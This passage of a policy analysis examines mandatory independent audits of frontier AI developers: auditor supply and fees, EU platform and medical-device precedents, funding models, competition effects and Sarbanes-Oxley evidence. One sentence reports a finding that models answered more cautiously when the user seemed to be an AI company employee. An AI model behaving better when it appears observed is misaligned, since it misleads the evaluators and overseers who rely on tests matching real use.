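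2. The deploying firm adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of openness, then chooses how closely to monitor it (m).
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − e. The regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, which appears with probability p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm). The constants α and β set how much openness and monitoring each contribute.

A deploying firm with evidence can recover a share δ/(1 + s) of its loss, where s is the cost of switching to another vendor. If δ is 1, a firm with no switching cost recovers everything, and a firm with a switching cost of 9 recovers a tenth. When switching costs are high, monitoring is hardly worth the effort, so the regulator gets less evidence and the vendor does less to prevent harm. The vendor meets the minimum standard of openness but never exceeds it, because more openness would only expose it to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson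 call this *proxy compliance*, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

An independent audit increases the vendor's exposure by an amount Δ, no matter how little the customer monitors. The first two rows of the table show Burnat and Davidson's worked example, with θ set to 0.6. The last two show the results of their equations for a customer with high switching costs.

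| Case | Switching cost (s) | Audit strength (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Prevention (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Hard to switch, modest audit | 9 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Hard to switch, strong audit | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The modest audit roughly halves both the customer's monitoring and the chance of harm. The customer saves less than 0.1% of the full loss from an accident on monitoring, while its expected loss falls from 36% to 19% of that full loss. If real customers are similar, counting only the checks they avoid, as in the $20 million example, leaves out most of what they gain.

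These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. They assume that a regulator acts on the auditor's evidence. If the penalty were half as large, the audit strength needed to prevent all harm would rise from 0.42 to 1.02. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become proxy compliance when the auditor and the client both benefit from appearing rigorous. Illinois developers choose their own auditors and face small penalties, so the effective value of Δ there could be low.

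Where penalties are weak, customers' ability to leave matters more. Suppose an audit reveals a weakness that will cost the maker of the customer-service assistant $5,500 a year in complaints. Switching models would cost at least $11,000 in retesting, so it pays only if the weakness would otherwise last more than two years. The company will probably stay and hope that the next release fixes it. DoorDash could act quickly on such a finding for most of its uses of Chinese models, but not for the one embedded in a larger system.

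The economic model has only one vendor and one period, so it leaves out customers who have not yet chosen a vendor. These customers have no switching costs, so a developer that wants their business has a reason to fix what an auditor finds, even if its existing customers can't leave. An audit report is therefore most useful to a deploying firm before it signs the contract.

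## Who can carry out the audits and what they charge

Frontier developers are about to hire auditors, more than a year before Illinois requires it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House published the deadline on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

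Desai points out that the accord behind the pledge doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. One developer could fulfill the pledge by hiring a team of twenty, and another by hiring a single consultant.

### The organisations that could do the work

Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce know frontier models best, but while they have worked inside the developers, they have not done compliance audits there. METR takes no money from frontier developers, so it would have to change that policy before it could sell them audits.

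*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to testing models. A rule against all such connections would exclude many of the people who can audit models.

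The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for audits but does not intend to sell them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that it is a think tank. He expects accounting, assurance and testing firms or start-ups to enter the business. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does plan a few pilot audits to work out how to do them.

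Accounting and assurance firms have many more staff and long experience of checking records, managing conflicts of interest and reviewing one another's work, but most have little experience of frontier models. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) has begun to address this by offering a joint package with AIUC, the AI insurance company. It combines a SOC 2 examination (a standard report on how a company protects data) with AIUC-1 certification. The package covers AI agents, so a developer would still need someone to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework.

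Technology contractors and testing laboratories could also carry out audits. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit matters such as how often a model writes software with security flaws. An AI auditor would first have to decide what to test, whereas laboratories that certify batteries can follow a detailed published standard.

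Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models by agreement with developers. They could contribute evidence to an audit, but they do not sell opinions on compliance.

None of these groups has all the skills needed, so Brundage suggests mixed teams drawn from an audit firm, a security-testing company, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That would be expensive even for a short audit, because if a developer has 15 kinds of specialist, the auditor has to find 15 people, some of whom may have only a few days' work.

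### What an auditor's time costs

AVERI's budget gives a rough price for specialist labour. By January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. The target works out to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

At that rate and 230 working days a year, the three weeks that one METR employee spent at Anthropic would cost about $30,000. Apollo's project at OpenAI, which took six people four months, would cost about $930,000. The guessed price of a basic AAL-1 audit, $300,000 to $600,000, would pay for roughly 8 to 16 months of one person's time, or a team of four for two to four months. The guess is therefore at least consistent with the budget.

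A commercial auditor would probably charge more, because it has to make a profit, insure itself against lawsuits and compete for staff. Kahn notes that few people combine technical expertise with knowledge of governance, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. If each auditor cost $1 million a year, the figure used earlier for a developer's researcher, a project the size of Apollo's would cost $2 million.

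### Whether qualified auditors exist

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that nobody could supply the audits that an Illinois bill would require. In testimony to the state legislature in May, titled *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) said the bill called for audits under "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although no such standards existed for frontier model safety and there was no recognised way to certify, license or oversee the auditors. Bos argued that developers would have to hire auditors who did not exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million, and asked legislators to drop the requirement, or at least delay it until an independent study found that qualified auditors and standards were available.

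People with no stake in the bill agree that standards are lacking. Krywko wrote in September that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit, and CDT says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. In August, Transluce found that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

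The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), called NetChoice's argument weak because the audits don't start until 2028, which gives developers and auditors about 18 months after the law's signing to prepare, and because the requirement will encourage firms to enter the market. A compliance audit is also modest in scope.

The second reason is stronger. Checking whether a company kept its own promises doesn't require a science of AI safety, and security assessors and accountants routinely do similar work from records. Two of the companies that would have to find auditors, OpenAI and Anthropic, also endorsed the bill, so they apparently weren't worried about failing to find them.

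However, this works only if the framework contains promises that someone can check. The NYU centre cites a developer that says it "may" ask outside experts for input, which would be true whatever the developer did. The centre wants developers to write more concrete frameworks and the state's emergency management agency to publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

### What happened when Europe audited online platforms

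The European Union began a similar experiment with social media companies, online shops and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia. The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

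Three of the four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY audited five of the eight social media platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists KPMG as TikTok's auditor, Deloitte as LinkedIn's and FTI Consulting as X's. Holistic AI, a much smaller company that specialises in AI governance, audited Wikipedia, as it describes in *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*.

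These auditors faced the problem that NetChoice raised. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections and public health, but nobody had agreed how to judge whether they had done it well. Albert found that most auditors responded by checking procedures. They asked whether the platform had a written risk assessment and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. Platforms must also assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether the clients should have assessed a particular feature.

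FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed an industry guideline against giving opinions on matters that the European Commission is already investigating, so it gave none on the obligations where FTI had been most critical. AliExpress was the only other platform of the original 19 to change auditors.

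Auditors can give negative opinions on the platforms that pay them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round, 19 of which received a negative overall opinion. KPMG does some of these audits, but anyone can check its count against the published reports. Only 6 per cent of opinions across all duties were negative, but in 43 per cent of the reports the auditor gave a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly told users its decisions on their complaints and how to challenge them.

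The platform audits suggest that Illinois will get its audit reports. Those reports will probably be reliable about dates, documents and approvals, but auditors will probably be cautious about judging how good a developer's risk assessment was. Large accounting firms may do much of the work even though the specialists know more about AI. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings will be able to replace the auditor, as X did.

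### What happened when medical-device certifiers were scarce

Medical device certification in the EU is a warning that audit capacity can take years to build. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules for devices and for *notified bodies*, the organisations that governments authorise to certify them. Every notified body had to qualify again, and only 18 had done so by 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' own association. As new firms entered, the number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 53 in its survey (2026).

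Medical device manufacturers had submitted 33,175 applications by October 2025 and received 17,549 certificates, according to Chen (2026) in *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*. Fewer applications are waiting than these totals suggest, because some were incomplete or went to a notified body without authority over that kind of device. When a manufacturer needs approval of both a product and its quality system, 60 per cent of notified bodies typically take 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 29 per cent take 19 to 24 months, according to a European Commission survey summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

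More certifiers would remove only part of the delay, because on average the manufacturer has the file for 58 per cent of the time and the certifier (the notified body) has it for 42 per cent. In an 18-month case, the manufacturer spends about ten and a half months preparing answers and documents. AI developers could likewise shorten their audits by keeping better records, even if auditors are scarce.

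More than half of the EU's medical device companies have reduced their product ranges, according to an EY study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. EY attributes this to the complexity of the rules in general, so the study doesn't show how many products companies dropped because of certifiers' fees or long waits.

Notified bodies' prices were hard to compare at first. The Commission now publishes links to every notified body's fees, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Publishes Links To Notified Bodies’ Medtech Fees*, but when the list appeared, only BSI had published how long its reviews took. According to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a 2026 regulation sets common rules for timetables and fee disclosure. A similar list for AI auditors would help a developer that is buying its first audit and does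 not know what a fair price is.

The Illinois Act is unlikely to create a queue of this size because it covers so few companies. If eight developers need an audit and each audit takes a little over one person-year, the top of the range for a basic audit, they would need about ten auditors in total. If each audit takes eight or nine people for a year, as a $5 million programme might, they would need about 70. Accounting firms could easily provide 70 people, but finding 70 who understand frontier models would be much harder. A law that covered thousands of deploying firms could produce a queue like the one for medical devices in Europe, although AI models in Illinois, unlike those devices, can go on sale without a certificate.

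### What could raise or lower the fees

All the developers covered by the Illinois Act will need an auditor in the same year. If only five good teams are available for eight developers, the teams can charge as much as developers will pay to avoid going without one. In Illinois, a developer without an auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million and some embarrassment. Under the FRONTIER Act the penalty could be $1 million a day, so a developer would pay far more to secure a team. Heavier penalties make developers more likely to comply, but they also let auditors charge more while auditors are scarce.

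A shortage of auditors might instead reduce quality. Brundage worries that auditors will produce many low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A developer that only wants to satisfy the law may accept such an audit. Because these audits would have low fees, low fees in 2028 would not prove that good audits are cheap.

Licensing can raise fees by limiting who can carry out audits. California's new registry law bars anyone who hasn't registered from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to hold a federal licence. If each government sets different conditions,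 an auditor will have to qualify several times.

The cost of a licence matters more in a market with few customers. Suppose an auditor spends $500,000 to obtain one. With 50 clients, it could recover the money by charging each $10,000. With two clients, it would need $250,000 from each, almost as much as the low estimate for a basic audit. On the other hand, a licence gives developers and their customers some assurance about quality, so they spend less checking the auditor.

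Strict rules can also leave a market to its largest firms. Fewer firms audit the EU's listed companies, banks and insurers than before the EU tightened its rules on financial audits, and the Big Four accounting firms still do most of the work, according to a European Commission analysis cited by ECMI, a research institute on capital markets. The analysis doesn't show that the rules caused the decline. Independence rules further narrow the choice of auditors in a small market. If Illinois copied the DSA's 12-month rule, a firm that had recently advised a developer on its safety controls could not audit those controls.

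New entrants would push fees down, and the DSA audits show that a small specialist can win a large client. Standard methods would also lower fees, since auditors would no longer have to design each audit from scratch. AVERI is developing tools to make audits cheaper, including BenchRisk, which rates the quality of the tests used to evaluate AI models. An auditor could use it to vouch for a developer's private tests without publishing them.

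Using AI agents in an audit saves labour but requires computing power. At AVERI's average cost, the 18 days that METR and Redwood's investigators spent at OpenAI were worth about $36,000, while the computing they used was worth about $400,000. People would have needed far longer to read the same records, so the agents probably saved money overall. But audits that rely on AI agents may become cheaper only if the price of computing falls.

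### How other industries divide the work

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing regimes to find out when governments do this. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's, for large online platforms.

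An audit can be divided into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditors did more where there were many routine audits.

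For AI, Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests through an API to private firms under public supervision. Under this division, private firms could do the Illinois audit. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be a private firm judging catastrophic risk with access to sensitive evidence, which is closer to the work that Stein and colleagues would give to a public body or auditors it appoints.

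The comparison describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether it works. The researchers also had to use crude measures, such as the length of technical standards to estimate how uncertain a risk is. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), their average ratings were 1.43 for radio devices and accounting, 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity, and between 1.7 and 2.86 for advanced AI. The range for AI is so wide that people could use it to argue for private auditors if they think the danger is modest, or for a public inspectorate if they fear a catastrophe.

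They also estimated how many public employees AI auditing might need. They scaled the number in each industry to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Industry | Public staff for auditing | Adjusted to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
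| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

From these figures, Stein and colleagues concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the same method would raise the aviation-based estimate from 600–900 to roughly 1,600–2,400. But auditors' work depends more on the number of developers and models than on revenue. The highest estimate in the table also comes from multiplying a staff of only 40 by more than 30. Stein and colleagues called the figures a first, simplistic estimate.

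### Who pays the auditor

The choice of who pays affects both the auditor's independence and where the cost ends up.

| Who pays | Example | Effect on independence | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Illinois; DSA audits | The auditor may want to be hired again | The company |
| All companies, through a levy | The EU's supervision of large platforms | No single company can dismiss the auditor | Companies, according to a formula |
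| Government | Public testing institutes | Independent of the companies, but exposed to politics and budget cuts | Taxpayers |
| Insurers | Proposed for AI | The insurer wants accurate findings, but mainly about losses it covers | Policyholders, through premiums |
| Donors | METR's work for developers | Depends on who the donors are | Donors |

X's change of auditor shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. A government could reduce that risk by adopting a proposal from Stein and colleagues, in which auditors are appointed from a pool according to their expertise. The developer could still pay the fee, but it could no longer replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one.

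With a levy, the money goes through a common fund. The EU charges large platforms for the Commission's supervision under the DSA, on top of what they pay their own auditors. The fees totalled €58.2 million, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, and several platforms have challenged them in court. The Commission spent €42.56 million in 2025 on the work that the levy supports, including the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Salaries and related overheads came to about €153,000 per person. The Commission recruited 80 people for the DSA that year, but later than planned, so it had less staff time than expected. A public AI auditor that paid similar salaries could find hiring even harder, because it would be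 competing with developers for staff.

Which developers pay most depends on how the levy is calculated. If audits of six developers cost $30 million in total, an equal split would charge each developer $5 million. A levy proportional to revenue would charge $15 million to a developer with half of the industry's sales and $300,000 to one with 1 per cent. Small developers would pay less this way, but a charge on revenue grows with every sale, so developers are more likely to pass it on to deploying firms than they would a fixed fee. Even so, if the six had combined revenue of $150 billion, the levy would be only 0.02 per cent of it.

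An industry body could collect the money instead of a government. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new body's independence would depend on whether the developers controlled its board and budget.

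Insurers could require an audit before they cover a developer or a business that relies on its models. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI talks to insurers often, and AIUC is one of its donors. An insurer loses money if it trusts a bad audit, so it has a reason to want a good one. But if a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion. Its auditors might concentrate on common, moderate losses and neglect the catastrophes the Illinois Act addresses.

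Donors already pay for some of the outside scrutiny of frontier developers. AVERI's money comes from foundations, companies and individuals, including current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and no single donor provides most of it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it free API credits. METR's donors also pay for its investigators, but a developer that hires a commercial firm for its Illinois audit will have to pay for the investigators itself.

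## Whether mandatory audits reduce competition among developers

An audit of a small developer usually costs less than an audit of a large one, but not in proportion to its sales. Opponents of audit mandates build an argument about competition on this fact:

1. Most of an audit's cost is fixed. The auditor has to learn the company's systems and interview its staff whether it has a thousand customers or a million.
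2. A developer with few sales therefore spends a larger share of its revenue on the audit.
3. Investors in a new developer compare the profit they expect with the money they have to put in. A fixed cost lowers the expected profit, so some of them don't invest.
4. The developers already in the market then have fewer rivals and can charge more or improve their models more slowly.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how the audit compares with the other costs of entry, and on when a new developer has to start paying for it. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $12 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. They expect $1.2 billion on average, a gain of $200 million. An audit programme costs $5 million a year, development takes three years, and a successful company operates for ten years after that. Ignoring interest,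 the expected costs are:

| When audits are due | Expected cost of audits | Expected gain after audits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $200 million |
| From the first day | $20 million | $180 million |
| Only after the company succeeds | $5 million | $195 million |

The investors go ahead in all three cases. Audits from the first day would stop only projects with an expected gain below $20 million, or 2 per cent of the investment. The Illinois Act is closer to the last row, because a developer needs an auditor only after its revenue passes $500 million, and a start-up that fails before then never pays for an audit.

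### Small developers and the cost of computing

The computing threshold in Illinois exempts nearly every small developer. At the chip performance and rental price assumed earlier for fine-tuning, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. A $5 million audit programme is 3.6 per cent of that, and a basic $600,000 audit is 0.4 per cent. The $139 million excludes salaries, failed experiments and the chips used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 70 such runs, so a company that can't pay for an audit almost certainly lacks the money to compete at the frontier.

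This protection could weaken if computing becomes cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations might then cost $35 million in a few years, which many more companies could afford. Illinois's revenue threshold would still exempt most of them, as would the FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue tests under federal law.

The argument is stronger in Europe, where the computing threshold is a tenth as high and applies regardless of revenue. A training run at that threshold would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. An external evaluation would add roughly 3 per cent, based on The Future Society's estimate of €410,000 for a larger model. A small company that signed the code of practice might have to pay this before it had any customers, unless it could use one of the exemptions.

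Small developers could also have trouble finding an auditor. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American financial reporting rules, small companies had to compete with large ones for a limited supply of auditors, and their audit fees rose sharply, according to *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008). If the largest AI developers hire the few experienced audit teams for 2028, a developer that has just passed the Illinois threshold may pay more for a worse audit.

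### Who supports and who opposes audit mandates

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. They objected mainly to the lack of auditors and standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

In its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice also argued that the cost of compliance does "disproportionate harm" to start-ups and other small firms because large, established companies can bear it more easily. It predicted that investors would discount Illinois companies and that researchers would move to states with clearer rules.

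The letter does not mention the revenue threshold, which exempts nearly all start-ups from the audit. NetChoice also wrote that frontier development needs substantial capital, a reason to doubt that an audit fee would determine which developers enter the market. Moving to another state might not exempt a large developer, because the Act also covers companies that deploy frontier models in Illinois. The prediction about investors is more plausible for a developer that expects to pass $500 million in revenue soon and can't yet find out what an audit will cost.

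In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said he supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that industry, civil society and labour groups had opposed an earlier draft of the bill.

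Audits divide legislators more than most other parts of frontier AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, but they differ on whether outsiders must check the work. New York legislators removed their requirement after it met "fierce opposition." A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require outside audits, but it is not close to passing.

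### Why OpenAI and Anthropic might want audits

A company that asks for regulation may be trying to hurt its competitors. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. The company accepts an expense because it hurts its rivals more. In the earlier example with four equal firms, a fee that drove one firm out raised the profit of each survivor from 16 to 140, so any of the four would have gained from the fee if another firm was the one to leave.

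The Illinois Act is a poor tool for driving out competitors because it exempts the developers that an audit fee is most likely to force out of the market. Google can pay the fee as easily as OpenAI can. The Act would work mainly against a developer with revenue slightly above $500 million, or one that gives its models away and so can't recover the fee from its users.

OpenAI and Anthropic may instead want one national rule. If 20 states each required a separate $600,000 audit, a developer would pay $12 million a year. Either company could easily afford that, so they probably worry more about conflicting duties, or about one state passing a much stricter law. Backing a state bill could still help bring about a national rule. The NYU centre expects differing state laws to eventually push Congress to pass a single one, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would override some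 state rules.

They may also be worried about the risks. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and both companies have since let in outside evaluators without being legally required to. But outside evaluators also reassure customers, and an audit against a framework the developer wrote itself is a small burden. CSIS found that the lightest of the nine approaches were Anthropic's own proposal and a set of commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul. It takes this as a sign that companies want flexibility, which does not necessarily mean they want less safety.

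Endorsing the Illinois Act fits all three motives. Other choices would distinguish between them better:

| What to look at | If the aim is to raise rivals' costs | If the aim is one national rule | If the aim is to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | The company opposes them | It has no strong view | It opposes them only where small developers' models are dangerous |
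| A federal audit law that leaves state laws in force | It supports the law | It opposes the law | It supports the law |
| Audits that could hold up its own releases | It opposes them unless rivals would lose more | It accepts them in exchange for overriding the states | It supports them |
| Share prices when a mandate becomes more likely | Leaders' shares rise and small rivals' fall | Leaders' shares rise only if the law overrides the states | No clear pattern |

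Anthropic's proposals are mixed evidence of its motives. The June plan would have let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own, which fits a concern about risk, but it would also have covered some start-ups that Illinois exempts. The October draft better fits a wish for one national rule, and it should make audits cheaper for rivals because it drops licences for evaluators. Knowing which parts of the FRONTIER Act OpenAI does not support would help in judging that company's motives.

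Private lobbying records would be better evidence of companies' motives than public endorsements. A company can also have several motives at once, and an audit law will have the same effect on competition whatever its supporters hoped for.

### Staying below a threshold

Exempting small developers may also give a growing company a reason to hold down its sales. Suppose a developer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and passing the Illinois revenue threshold costs it $5 million a year. A developer that expects revenue of $505 million would be better off holding it to $499 million, perhaps by delaying a contract until January, because it would lose $3 million in profit but save $5 million. A developer that expects $600 million would lose about $50 million in profit to save the same $5 million, so it would buy the audit. The threshold should therefore affect only developers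 very close to it, and a company that doubles its sales every year would be that close only briefly.

A developer could not avoid an audit by splitting itself in two, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates' revenue. But it could license its model to an unrelated company and record only the licence fee as revenue. It could also stop training just short of 10^26 operations, which might reduce the model's performance very little. The public would then have an unaudited model almost as capable as an audited one.

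The FRONTIER Act leaves a larger gap because its revenue test would exempt a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost large and small companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-studied example of an audit mandate with a size threshold. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires its outside auditor to check that assessment. Larger companies had to comply from 2004, but regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a *public float* (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from 404(b).

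Small companies already spent a larger share of their revenue on financial audits than large ones did. Fox News reported Government Accountability Office figures showing that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of 1.14 per cent of revenue in audit fees, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 0.13 per cent. Most of the smallest companies did not yet have to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it can't explain much of this gap. A RAND study, summarised by the publication CFO, found that the law widened the gap. Among companies worth $75 million to $250 million, audit fees rose from 0.29 to 0.56 per cent of revenue. Companies of that size that did not file internal-control reports spent 0.39 per cent.

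The cost of a company's own compliance work is also partly fixed. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on this work, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, while spending $1.8 million would take 0.018 per cent at one with $10 billion.

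Researchers measure what the auditor requirement adds by comparing companies on either side of the threshold. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies that could postpone compliance in 2004, such as one with a float of $74 million, with similar ones that could not, such as one with $76 million. Some companies might have deliberately kept their float down, so he used each company's float in 2002, before anyone knew about the rule, to predict which side it would fall on. Compliance raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for an average company in his sample, which was worth about $135 million. It made reported earnings more conservative, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

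Jenny McCallen and three other professors, writing on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, used a similar method to study companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million. GAO instead followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022.

| Study | Years | Effect on audit fees | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliev | 2004 | 86% higher | Lower market value for small companies |
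| McCallen and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 50% higher | Selling and administrative expenses 25% higher |
| GAO | 2019–2023 | Median rise of $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change | Fees also rose by a median of $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after |

GAO's percentage is lower partly because its companies were probably larger. Fees rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, which suggests a fee of about $1.7 million before the change. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that fees were 19 per cent higher for companies subject to the requirement. It warns that its sample does not represent all public companies. One small biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

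It is less clear whether the burden shrinks with experience. GAO found that fees levelled off after the first year. McCallen and colleagues found that the extra costs dropped in 2009 and 2010, but from 2011 they were back to about their early level, after regulators began to examine auditors' work on internal controls more closely. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, although the auditing standard had not changed since 2007. The same could happen to AI developers if regulators come to expect more from auditors than the law's text requires.

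Exempting small companies may leave out those that most need an audit. In a sample of 100 corrections to published accounts, GAO found that 73 per cent of exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of non-exempt companies. But McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor requirement made accounts more reliable.

### Companies that stayed below $75 million

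Some companies changed their behaviour to remain exempt. Gao and colleagues compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before and after the law. From 2003 to 2005 the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second financial quarter, at the end of which regulators measured the float. The differences were smaller for companies further from the exemption threshold.

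Investors apparently approved of the exemption. Gao and colleagues cite two studies that found exempt companies' share prices rose when regulators announced further delays. Researchers could test the motives discussed above by using the same method on listed AI developers.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) measured how common avoidance was. Without a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly with size, so an unusual cluster just below $75 million is a sign of avoidance. Dharmapala collected floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and fitted a curve to the companies further from the threshold. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 higher, or about 13 per cent. He found no cluster before the law, and almost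 none after 2009.

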